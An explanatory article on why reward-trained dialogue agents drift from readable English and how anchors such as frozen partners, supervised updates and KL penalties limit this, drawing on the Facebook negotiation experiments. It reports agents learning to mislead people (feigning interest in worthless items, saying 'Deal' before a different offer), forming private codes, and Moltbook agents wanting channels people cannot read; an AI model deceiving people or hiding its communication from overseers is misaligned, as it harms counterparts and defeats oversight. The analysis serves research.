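# Anchoring dialogue agents to a fixed human-imitating model: how it keeps their language readable and what it costs

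## Why agents that learn by talking drift away from human language

A dialogue agent is a computer program that exchanges messages with a person or another program to achieve a goal, such as agreeing on a price, booking a table, or describing a picture so that someone else can pick it out. Researchers commonly train these agents in two stages. The agent first imitates human text, then practises the task and is rewarded for doing it well. In the second stage, its English often gets worse even as its task score keeps rising. It repeats words, makes grammatical errors and gives ordinary words meanings that people don't. This is called language drift. An anchor is anything in training that ties the agent's language to human usage, and most anchors rely on a fixed model that imitates people.

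The problem is nearly a decade old and still unsolved. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) calls it the central challenge for programs that talk to each other, because their private codes are efficient but hard to read, and attempts to translate them back are still unreliable. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that starting with agents that speak English does not prevent this drift once they are trained specifically to cooperate.

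### Imitation first, reward second

In the first stage, a model learns from human dialogues to predict each word from the words before it and what the speaker knew at the time. The resulting supervised model usually writes fluently.

An agent trained only to imitate people is often bad at its task, because it learns to say what people tend to say rather than what would get the task done. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found in *Deal or No Deal?* that pure imitation made their negotiating agents too willing to compromise. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, mention restaurant-booking agents that recommend generic locations.

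Training therefore has a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to a good score more likely. In the negotiation game of Lewis and colleagues, two players divide a set of books, hats and balls, and each player's score is the value of the items they get. Each player has their own private values for the items, and the whole set is worth ten points to each of them. At the end, both players record the split they think they agreed on, and if the records conflict, both get zero.

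A common way to turn the score into learning is a rule called REINFORCE. For a message m sent in situation s, with reward R, it changes the agent's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log π(m | s)

where π(m | s) is the probability that the agent sends m, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would raise that probability fastest. A positive reward makes the message likelier next time and a negative one makes it rarer. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, derive the rule for two talking agents and credit every utterance in a dialogue with the same final reward. This matters for language. If an agent happens to stutter and the deal still goes through, the stutter gets reinforced along with everything else.

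Ideally the agent would practise with people, but it needs thousands of conversations, so researchers normally let it practise with a second model. In self-play, agents practise with copies of themselves or with each other. Whether the second model also learns greatly affects how far the agent drifts from human language.

### Why a private code costs nothing

Two agents might, for example, negotiate over one book, one hat and three balls. The sender, which produces the message, gets 2 points for each ball. The receiver, which must act on the message, gets points only for the book and the hat. The obvious deal gives the sender the balls, for 6 points, and it goes through if the receiver records the same split.

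Suppose the sender can write either "I take three balls" or "ball ball ball", and that a receiver trained only by imitation interprets the sentence correctly nine times in ten and the string once in ten. The sentence then earns 5.4 points on average and the string 0.6. If the receiver is a frozen partner, meaning that its parameters stay fixed while the sender learns, these averages don't change, and reinforcement learning trains the sender to stop using the string.

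If the receiver learns too, the points each message earns do change. The receiver's own points also depend on matching records, so it learns what "ball ball ball" means each time the message is followed by a split that gives the sender three balls. After enough practice both messages earn close to 6, and the reward no longer gives the sender a reason to prefer one over the other. "Ball ball ball" has become a codeword, a phrase with a private meaning that a human reader would have to guess in this easy case and would not guess in harder ones.

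The sender can get from the sentence to the string in small steps, whereas switching all at once would badly hurt performance at first. If it drops "I", the receiver still copes almost as well and then adapts to the shorter form, so the next omission does little harm either. Nothing pushes the agents back towards English. Far more strings fall outside English than within it, so an agent moving among equally good messages will tend to leave the language. Lu and colleagues write that agents that optimise only for task completion have "no incentive to preserve the initial language structure". Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, likewise regard drift as the expected result of any reward that ignores language.

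The toy case is close to a real one. In an interview quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, Dhruv Batra, who worked on the Facebook negotiators, gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. He compared this to the shorthand that human communities create. The comparison is only partly fair, because people have to be able to teach their shorthand to newcomers, and two programs that talk only to each other do not.

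Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give the argument a mathematical form. They study language models that write out their working (a chain of thought) before an answer and that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. There is no second agent here. Still, the same model writes the working and then reads it to produce the answer, so sender and receiver learn together in the fullest sense. Sullivan and Koller define drift as

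LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a question, P is the distribution of working and answers that people would write, π is the model's distribution, and E is the average over questions. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and can grow without limit as they differ more.

Reward training can provably end at any amount of drift, even if the score never falls, because the reward depends only on the answer and doesn't constrain the working that leads to it. Imitation training provably limits drift to a finite amount, because its data come from one source at a fixed distance from human language. It can also be proved that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a strictly higher reward.

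The last theorem is less worrying than it sounds. The reward-maximising model puts all its probability on one answer per question, which is enough to make the divergence infinite even if the working stays in flawless English. Sullivan and Koller grant that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, though they still count it as drift. They also leave open how much reward agents lose in practice under a given cap. The theorem on reward training shows only that drift is possible. Experiments are needed to find out how far agents actually drift and what is lost by preventing it.

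### Codes invented from scratch

Agents that start with no language show what kind of language reward alone produces. Several groups had reported that such agents invent codes that people can interpret. Kottur and colleagues doubted that this happens without help, and tested it with a guessing game called Task & Talk. The game has 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent sees an object. The other can't see it but must find out two of its attributes, such as colour and style. Over two rounds, they exchange single symbols that have no meaning at the start of training. The asking agent then guesses, and both receive +1 for a correct pair or −10 otherwise. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and kept the rest for testing.

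With 64 symbols per agent, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own arbitrary labels. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a filled red triangle. The pair solved the task for every training object but only 25.6% of the unseen ones, because new combinations of attributes had no labels.

The next setup gave the asking agent three symbols, one per attribute, and the answering agent twelve, one per value. The asking agent encoded its whole task in its first symbol instead of using each symbol to ask about one attribute, and the answering agent's second symbol made sense only in combination with its first. Their success rate on unseen objects was 38.5%.

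Only a harsher restriction produced a code that an outsider could learn. Kottur and colleagues limited the answering agent to four symbols and wiped its memory between rounds, so it could no longer change a symbol's meaning from one round to the next. After that, a given question symbol always meant colour, and the answer 1 to it always meant blue. Success on unseen objects rose to 74.4%.

All three codes worked perfectly on the training objects, so they earned the same reward. The orderly code appeared when the experimenters made the disorderly ones impossible. An agent that first imitates people has the advantage of starting with readable language, but it would earn the same reward for an unreadable language that worked equally well. The most restricted pair also did best with new objects, so restricting language need not hurt performance. This is weak evidence about English, because the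 game is tiny and the agents never used English.

### Three kinds of drift

"Drift" covers failures that look quite different in the agents' text. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) sorted them into three kinds, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to choose the right one.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One of their speakers, trained on reward alone, produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. In the milder form, the agent drops words its partner doesn't need. Lu and colleagues give the example of "is it a cat?" becoming "is cat?".

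Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. For example, one speaker used "tree" to mean the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree". The sentence is correct English, so only someone looking at the picture would notice the mistake.

In pragmatic drift, words keep their literal meaning, but the speaker and listener take them to convey something more. In one example, a speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture the speaker meant, but the listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suppose that the two had settled on an extra meaning, perhaps a yellow hat or even the brightness of the pixels. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture, so every sentence it sent was true and fluent.

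Lu and colleagues call the third kind functional drift and describe it as language that results in unexpected actions, such as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another. The two notions differ slightly, since one concerns how a partner interprets a message and the other concerns what an agent does after it, but in both cases a reader who understands every word still expects the wrong thing.

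### Ways to anchor the language

Most of the remedies are variations on five ideas.

- With a frozen partner, the agent practises against a supervised model that never changes, so its messages have to work on a reader of ordinary English; Lewis and colleagues adopted this after seeing both agents leave human language when both were learning.
- A divergence penalty deducts from the reward an amount proportional to the agent's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the supervised model it started as.
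- A language-model score added to the reward pays the agent extra for messages that a separate model of English finds probable.
- Repeated supervised updates return the agent to human examples throughout the second stage (Lewis and colleagues made one such update after every four reward updates), a measure that Facebook described as keeping the algorithm from developing its own language.
- With a frozen text generator, a fixed model proposes sentences and the reward trains only the choice among them; Lazaridou and colleagues drew 20 candidate captions at a time.

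A language-model score and a frozen partner guard against different kinds of drift. The score measures only whether a message is well-formed. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a message is supposed to convey two elephants and one lion, but "democracy is a political system" would still score as good English. A frozen partner can't adapt to the sender, so the two can't develop codewords together. But the partner is still a neural network that produces some response to any string, so the sender may find odd phrasings that work only on that network.

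Each method raises three questions: how it affected the task score, both with the training partner and with people; how it affected exploration, meaning the agent's trying of messages that the supervised model would seldom produce; and who checked that the language was readable. A rare message may be a codeword or a clever offer absent from the human data, and an anchor can suppress both. A partner that trained alongside the agent is a poor judge of readability because the two can succeed by using a private code. Automatic scores can catch broken grammar and some changed meanings, but catching a case like "Mike has a hat" requires someone outside the pair to act on the message and get it wrong.

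## Deal or No Deal: a negotiator trained against a frozen partner

The 2017 Facebook negotiators that Lewis and colleagues tested on people wrote ordinary English, although the project is the best-known case of language drift. Training against a frozen partner and repeatedly imitating human dialogues kept the agents' language from drifting. The agents scored far better against that partner than against people, largely because the partner accepted demands that people refused.

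### Learning to imitate 5,808 negotiations

The human examples came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Pairs of American workers played the item-splitting game by typing messages, earning 15 cents a dialogue and another 5 cents for a maximal score. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 scenarios, each a set of five to seven items with the two players' private values. Every item was worth something to at least one player and some were worth something to both, so the two players could never both get all ten points. After ten turns, a player could end the game without a deal, and both then got zero. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. Four in five ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0.

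Each dialogue supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. An example begins with the player's goals g, six integers that give the number and value of each type of item. It continues with the words x that the two players wrote and ends with the split o that the player recorded. The supervised model is a small recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. It learned to predict both the words and the split by minimising

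L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_0…x_{t−1}, g) − 0.5 × Σ log p(o_j | x, g)

The sum over the words x_t gets smaller as the network gives higher probability to what people wrote. The sum over the numbers o_j, which has half the weight, works the same way for the split they recorded.

The network learns to predict what both negotiators say, so it can play either one. Lewis and colleagues trained one copy further and used another as its practice partner.

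### Reward training with two anchors

Call the learning copy A and the frozen copy B. A practice game runs as follows.

1. A and B take turns writing messages, drawing each word at random according to the network's probabilities.
2. When one of them marks the negotiation as finished, both record a split, and A earns r points.
3. Each word x_t that A wrote receives a credit of R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ). T is the length of the dialogue, μ is the average reward so far, and γ = 0.95 gives more credit to words near the end.
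4. A's parameters move in the direction Σ R(x_t) ∇ log p(x_t | x_0…x_{t−1}, g), summed over A's own words. B's parameters stay as they were.

This is REINFORCE applied word by word. If A has been averaging 5 points and now earns 8, its last word gets a credit of 3 and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.8. If A earns 0, those credits are −5 and about −3. Scores in this game are never negative, so a poor deal can make its words less likely only because the average is subtracted.

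After every four updates of this kind, A made one supervised update on 16 examples from the human data. Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086 practice games, so A made about a thousand supervised updates on about 16,000 human examples. It therefore went through the human dialogues about another one and a half times while it learned from reward.

B anchors A's language by limiting which messages lead to reward. The supervised updates act on the wording directly, by raising the probability of what people wrote, whether or not it would have brought A any reward.

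Another setting probably also kept A close to human usage, although Lewis and colleagues adopted it to reduce random variation in training. They doubled the network's raw word scores before drawing each word, which squares the odds between any two words. If the network gives an ordinary word ten times the probability of an odd one, A writes the ordinary word a hundred times as often. A therefore had little chance to try unusual wordings, whether good or bad.

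Lewis and colleagues froze B because they found that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". They report no ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect) and no figures for the pairs that diverged. They used both anchors together, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed.

Freezing the partner was necessary if the diverging pairs drifted despite regular supervised updates. If they had no such updates, adding some might have been enough, and both agents could have gone on learning. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, later told Snopes that some initial experiments rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, not for using good English. This suggests the diverging pairs had neither a frozen partner nor supervised updates, in which case nobody had shown that freezing was needed. But his statement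 was short and meant for the public, so it doesn't settle the question.

### Rollouts: planning without changing the weights

Lewis and colleagues also used a method that improved the agents without further training. An agent that picks the likeliest reply to an offer often picks a poor one, because it accepts too readily. There are only a few ways to word an acceptance but many ways to word a counter-offer, so the probability of countering is spread over many sentences and each acceptance looks likelier than any single counter-offer.

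With rollouts, the agent looks ahead before each message, without changing the network's weights. It draws ten candidate messages from the network and simulates the rest of the dialogue five times for each, writing both its own future messages and its partner's. It multiplies the points it would get from each simulated ending by the probability it gives to that split, because the agents earn nothing if they record different splits. It then sends the candidate with the highest average.

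Suppose the partner's offer is worth 4 points. If the agent replies "deal", all five simulations end at 4. If it makes a counter-offer, three simulations might end at 8 points, one at 4 and one at 0. The counter-offer averages 5.6 points, ignoring the probability weights, so the agent sends it.

Every candidate is a message the network might have written anyway, so rollouts affect what the agent says much more than how it says it. But the network also predicts the partner's replies in the simulations, based on the same dialogues B learned from. If real people are less accommodating than the simulated partner, the agent will choose messages based on replies it is unlikely to get.

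### Scores against the frozen model and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on scenarios not used in training, first against the supervised model and then against Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few seemed to realise this was false. In the table, each pair of scores gives the agent's points first.

| Agent | Score against supervised model | Deals | Score against people | Deals | Score against people, agreed deals only |
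|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| RL agent | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Supervised model with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| RL agent with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the agent's score against the supervised model from 5.4 to 7.1, and adding rollouts raised it to 8.3.

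Lewis and colleagues also claim to show, for the first time, that reward training makes dialogue agents of this type outperform their supervised counterparts against people. But their RL agent averaged fewer points than the supervised model, 4.3 against 4.7. It scored higher, by 6.4 to 6.2, only when games that ended without a deal were excluded. Excluding them favours a stubborn agent, which tends to fail to reach a deal in games where the other side would have conceded little. The RL agent did trail its human partners by less than the supervised model did (0.7 points instead of 1.1), but only because the people's scores fell by more than its own.

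The results with rollouts don't support the claim either. The RL agent with rollouts beat its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, but it still earned slightly less than the supervised model did without them. The supervised model with rollouts, which had no reward training, scored 5.2 against people, the highest result and 0.6 points more than the RL agent with rollouts. Planning improved scores against people, but reward training against the frozen partner seems to have lowered them.

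Facebook's best agent, which used both methods, did about as well as the people it faced, and Facebook announced that it had matched human negotiators. But the agent earned 4.6 points, well short of the 6.0 that Lewis and colleagues report for people negotiating with each other. The announcement also doesn't mention that more than four in ten of the agent's games with people ended without a deal.

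Optimizing for reward did improve the deals in one respect, and anchoring the language didn't prevent it. More of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. Of the deals that people made with the supervised model, 66.2% were Pareto optimal, compared with 69.1% for the RL agent and 82.4% for the RL agent with rollouts. The figure for human pairs was 76.9%.

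### How human the language remained

Lewis and colleagues measured the distance from human language mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(x_t | x_0…x_{t−1}, g) )

A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On human dialogues kept out of training, perplexity rose from 5.47 for the supervised model to 5.86 for the RL agent. This means the typical probability the model gave to the word a person wrote fell slightly, from 18.3% to 17.1%.

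On another measure, the RL agent was as human-like as the supervised model. Lewis and colleagues had each agent rank 2,083 human messages as possible next turns, then recorded the rank of the one a person had actually sent. The average rank was 522 for the supervised model and 518 for the RL agent, where lower is more human-like. Adding rollouts raised these averages to 844 and 860. Rollouts don't change the weights, so the higher numbers reflect unusual choices of what to say more than damaged English. Lewis and colleagues warn that a rise in perplexity may also come from a different strategy rather than worse language.

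Both measures test how well an agent predicts text that people wrote. An agent could do this well and still produce odd phrases when they increased its reward, so the agents' own messages are better evidence of readability. Lewis and colleagues found that 76% of the supervised model's messages in self-play repeated a training sentence word for word, and that nearly all the new ones they examined were fluent English when read in isolation. People could also negotiate with all four agents.

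None of this directly tests whether people understood the messages the way the agents used them. The agreement rate is an indirect check, because a deal counts only if both sides record the same split, but it can't separate misunderstandings from refusals. Lewis and colleagues attribute the extra failures largely to aggressive bargaining, and the rest of their evidence supports this.

### A partner that gives in

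Reward training raised the rate of agreement slightly with the frozen model, from 87.9% to 89.9%, but lowered it with people, from 76.5% to 67.3%. So in practice games against the frozen model, the agent could demand more without losing deals.

The agents that optimised for reward tended to learn a crude strategy of rephrasing the same demand at every turn. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) explains that this worked in training because a supervised partner often agrees after a few turns of insistence, but that people get annoyed. Many of the people Lewis and colleagues recruited preferred to walk away with nothing.

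*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same game, in which the two sides had to divide two books, a hat and three balls. The hat was worth 7 of the supervised partner's 10 points, and the books were worth nothing to it. The RL agent asked for the balls, the hat and a book. The partner offered the agent the balls and a book but kept the hat. The agent then said it would take the balls and the hat, and the partner answered "deal". The agent got 8 points and the partner got zero, which it would also have got by refusing.

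Chawla and colleagues trace this behaviour to the human data. About 80% of the dialogues end in agreement, so a model that imitates them learns to agree, however bad the deal. An agent that practises only with such a model seldom meets a partner that refuses to give in, so it has little reason to try a concession. When two copies of the RL agent played each other, they got stuck, each repeating its demands.

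This is overfitting to the partner, where the agent learns the habits of one model and does worse with other partners. Larger models have the same problem. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained nine-billion-parameter language models on this game against frozen partners. The agents reached a deal in 86 to 90% of games with their training partner, but in only 46 to 56% of games with a copy of themselves.

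The trouble could come from freezing the partner or from the choice of partner. Chawla and colleagues tried a tougher frozen partner. They trained an RL agent in the standard way, then froze it and used it to train a new agent that again started from the supervised model. Any dialogue that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, with zero points for both sides. They then tested each agent in about 100 conversations with people. The standard agent failed to reach a deal in 19.8% of them and the new one in 9.7%. People averaged 6.2 points with the new agent and 4.7 with the standard one. The new agent itself averaged 5.9 points and the standard one 5.6, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

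Changing the reward also reduced failed deals. Chawla and colleagues tried a "fair" reward, which is the agent's points minus 0.75 for every point of difference between the two players' scores. An 8 to 0 split is then worth only 2 to the agent, while a 6 to 6 split is worth 6. Agents trained with this reward failed to reach a deal with people in only 5 to 6% of conversations, even if they had practised with the compliant supervised model. Practising with a compliant partner therefore does most harm when the agent's reward ignores the other player's score.

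So a frozen partner doesn't have to produce a stubborn agent. But the tougher partner ties the agent less closely to human language, because it has already been through reward training and no longer purely imitates people. Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent against partners with a variety of personalities, without keeping the partner fixed, and training became unstable. They say that Lewis and colleagues had the same problem. This only partly supports the original reason for freezing the partner, since unstable training doesn't necessarily mean that the agent stopped using readable English.

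### Clear sentences that mislead

Some of the tactics the agents learned were readable but misleading. In one game there were four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats had any value for the agent, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else, including the books, which were worth nothing to it. When the person refused, the agent asked for only the hats. The person agreed and got 6 points, while the agent got the maximum of 10.

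Lewis and colleagues interpret the opening as feigned interest in the books, so that the agent could later give them up as a supposed concession. They write that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The dialogue also fits a simpler explanation, in which the agent opens with a large demand and, when refused, drops whatever is worthless to it. Under either explanation, the person understood every sentence and was misled only about what the agent valued.

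Anchoring offers weak protection against deception. People in the dataset were generally honest, so the supervised model assigns deceptive messages a low probability, but a high enough expected score can outweigh that. The wording of a deceptive message would seem normal to a reader, and a measure of fluency would not flag it.

The agents' use of the word "deal" comes closer to drift. The RL agent with rollouts often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposed a different split, which its human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happens because messages beginning with "I agree" usually come at the end of a dialogue in the human data, and partners seldom bargain further after them. A model trained on those dialogues therefore predicts that the other side will accept whatever follows, and the agent learns to open its offers this way.

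This is a kind of pragmatic drift, in which the agent uses "deal" for its effect on one network and misleads a person who takes the word literally. Freezing the partner didn't prevent this, and the supervised updates were unlikely to correct it, since people ordinarily write both "deal" and counter-offers.

### The "secret language" of summer 2017

The agents that became famous had drifted away from English. They came from experiments that Lewis and colleagues had abandoned, and were not the ones in these results.

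Facebook published its blog post on 14 June 2017, and the first reports were calm. Axios, in *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate*, described agents that spoke grammatical English and sometimes used deceit. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) mentioned the remark about divergence and explained that the researchers had adjusted their model to address the divergence.

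A month later, the magazine Fast Co. Design printed two lines from the agents whose language had drifted, and Snopes reproduces them. Bob wrote "I can can I I everything else", and Alice replied that balls "have zero to me", then repeated "to me" many times. The next day, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that artificial intelligence threatened human civilisation, and Snopes thinks his warning affected how people read the story.

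By the end of July, many outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut the system down. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) mocked the coverage, including the Sun's headline "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian broadcaster's talk of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) pointed out that the alarm in the British papers was based on a single blog post from June. According to the fact-checkers at BOOM, the researchers had only reprogrammed the agents, which some outlets reported as a shutdown.

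Mike Lewis corrected the story in his statement to Snopes: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the team wanted agents that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which they misused English, and it changed the method. Researchers routinely stop jobs on their computers, and the newspapers had described this as shutting down AI. The Independent, which had run the story, carried a note that the researchers had not acted out of fear. Lewis's colleague Dhruv Batra called the coverage "clickbaity", as Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* reported, and said that agents inventing languages had been a research topic for decades.

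The published method relies on the frozen partner and the supervised updates to keep the agents' language readable. It does not reward the agents for using English correctly, though people often describe the remedy that way. Lewis told Snopes that later experiments used such a reward.

It is also unclear how much of a language the two agents had. The Register thought they were hardly speaking one at all. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, quotes a slightly different version of Bob's line and translates it as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". This translation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment, such as changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other agent records a different split. Neither the paper nor the blog post describes one.

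Kahn wrote his article because the scare had returned. In February 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, were posting about wanting private channels that people couldn't read. Kahn points out that the cause was almost certainly different this time. The Facebook agents drifted because they were learning from reward, whereas the models on Moltbook had finished training and weren't learning from their conversations. He thinks the Moltbook agents were probably imitating science fiction and ordinary human posts, and Batra added that their training text no doubt included news coverage of his own experiment.

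## The penalty for diverging from a human-imitating model

A divergence penalty acts directly on an agent's wording, growing as the agent departs from its reference model, whereas a frozen partner limits the agent's language only through the partner's responses. With the penalty, the partner can keep learning, and a single number, the penalty strength β, controls how strongly the agent is held to the reference model.

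### What the divergence measures

The KL divergence of an agent π from a reference model π₀ in situation s is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(m | s) × log( π(m | s) / π₀(m | s) )

where the sum runs over all possible messages m. The ratio is how many times likelier the agent is to send m than the reference. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the messages the agent sends. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

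The penalty averages over what the agent writes, so it is mild when the agent keeps to a few of the reference's common messages and severe when it writes messages the reference rarely would. Suppose the reference sends a certain clear offer 60% of the time. An agent that always sends that offer diverges by log(1/0.6), or about 0.5 nats. An agent that always sends a codeword the reference would use once in a thousand messages diverges by 6.9 nats. Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift takes the two models in the opposite order. It averages over what people would write, so it becomes infinite if the agent completely stops using something people say.

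### The optimum

Training with the penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(m | s) × R(m) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

which is the expected reward minus β for every nat of divergence. In practice, the training program asks the reference model how probable the agent's latest message was and subtracts β × log(π/π₀) from that message's reward. The log-ratio of a message is the sum of the log-ratios of its words, so each unlikely word adds to the deduction.

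*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible agent. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ × (Σ π(m | s) − 1) to the objective. It then differentiates with respect to the probability of one message and sets the result to zero:

R(m) − β × ( log( π(m | s) / π₀(m | s) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

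Solving for the probability gives

π*(m | s) = π₀(m | s) × exp( R(m) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each message keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

The equation before last also shows why the optimum is a mixture of messages. Under it, the reward left after the penalty, R(m) − β × log(π/π₀), is the same for every message. If this were higher for one message than for the others, the agent would gain by sending that message more often, which would raise π/π₀, and therefore the penalty, until the advantage was gone. The argument doesn't require m to be a sentence, and Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, used a similar penalty on game moves.

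### An offer, a demand and a codeword

Suppose an agent can send a clear offer, a blunt demand or a codeword. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001, and they earn rewards of 5, 6 and 9. The codeword might earn more because a partner that trained alongside the agent responds to it more reliably. The formula gives these shares:

| Penalty strength β | Clear offer | Blunt demand | Codeword | Average reward |
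|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 5.40 |
| 2 | 47.4% | 52.0% | 0.6% | 5.54 |
| 1 | 34.5% | 62.4% | 3.1% | 5.75 |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 45.2% | 45.7% | 7.28 |
| 0.25 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 8.99 |

The agent rarely uses the codeword at β = 1 but says almost nothing else at β = 0.25. The codeword becomes more common than the demand when β falls just below 0.501. Most of the change happens over a narrow range of β, so if someone lowers β to improve the score, the language may stay readable for a while and then quickly become unreadable.

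The threshold comes from dividing the formula for one message by the formula for another. A codeword c stays less likely than an ordinary message m only as long as

R(c) − R(m) < β × log( π₀(m | s) / π₀(c | s) )

The demand is 399 times as likely as the codeword under the reference model, and log 399 is about 6. At β = 1, the codeword would need 6 extra points to match the demand, but it has only 3. At β = 0.25, it needs only 1.5.

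In the earlier example of "I take three balls" and "ball ball ball", the two messages earned almost the same reward, so even a weak penalty would have favoured the sentence. The penalty must be stronger to have the same effect when the code is better for the task, for instance because it is shorter or more precise.

The penalty also depends on how probable the words are, so it can miss an ordinary, highly probable phrase that is used with a private meaning. When the Facebook negotiators opened a counter-offer with "Deal", they used a word that the supervised model often produced, so a penalty would have deducted little for it.

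### Why a reward for likely sentences is different

A simpler anchor adds the reference model's log-likelihood to the reward, so that the agent earns R(m) + β × log π₀(m | s). Lee and colleagues used a reward of this kind with agents that translate. It looks similar to the penalty, but it leaves out one term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the relation as a lemma:

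−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(m | s) × log π₀(m | s)

The sum on the right is the average log-likelihood. H(π) is the agent's entropy, which measures how varied its messages are and is zero if it always sends the same one.

Without the entropy term, the best agent always sends the message with the highest total. In the example at β = 1, the totals are 4.5 for the offer, 5.1 for the demand and 2.1 for the codeword, so the agent makes the demand every time. With β above about 2.5, it makes the offer every time. The agent switches to the codeword at the same threshold as before, but all at once. If several replies earn the same reward, the agent always chooses the one most probable under the reference model, which in conversation tends to be a stock phrase. With the KL penalty, equally rewarded replies keep their proportions from the reference model.

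Rewarding only entropy, or variety, would not keep the language readable either. It is equivalent to penalising divergence from a reference model that assigns every string the same probability, and most strings are gibberish.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) compared the two anchors in a program that writes melodies. They trained a network on 30,000 songs, kept a fixed copy as the reference, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of composition such as staying in key. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until the reference gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, no better than picking at random from the 38 options. The anchored versions stayed closer to the songs, and listeners on Mechanical Turk preferred all of them to the reference. The listeners' ratings of the log-likelihood version and the better KL version did not differ significantly.

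Jaques and colleagues knew that the log-likelihood version would learn to play one best note each time, so after training they had it draw notes at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. This restored some of the variety that the reward did not encourage, so their result doesn't show that the entropy term is unnecessary.

### Messages the agent never tries

The formula for the optimum assumes that the agent knows the reward for every message. A real agent learns these rewards by sending messages, and at first it sends each one about as often as the reference model would.

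Suppose the reference model gives a message a one-in-a-million chance of being sent. If each of the 4,086 practice games that Lewis and colleagues ran had offered one opportunity to send it, the message would have had about a 0.4% chance of appearing at all. Even after a million games, the agent would have a 37% chance of never having tried it. One success would then raise the message's probability only slightly. This is true whether the message is a codeword or a good argument that nobody in the human data happened to make.

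Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary reward training directly changes an output's probability only if the model produces that output. The probabilities of other outputs change indirectly, because probabilities must add up to 1 or because the model generalises from similar cases. In a small test, the researchers rewarded a language model for avoiding toxic language when completing "This man is a" with at most two more tokens (words or pieces of words). The total probability of swear words fell quickly and then levelled off, because by then the model rarely produced one to learn from. A codeword that has become rare could persist in the same way.

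An agent that starts from a supervised model begins with the same blind spots even at β = 0, so the penalty is only part of the cause of this rarity. The penalty also makes gradual change harder. The small steps that lead an unanchored agent into a private code could also lead it to an original argument. With the penalty, each step has to raise the reward by at least as much as it raises the penalty.

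Within ordinary usage, though, the penalty can help the agent explore. An agent trained on reward alone may find a reply that works fairly well and stop trying others. The penalty's entropy term rewards the agent for varying its replies, so it keeps collecting evidence about messages that are reasonably likely under the reference model.

### Chatbots trained on people's reactions

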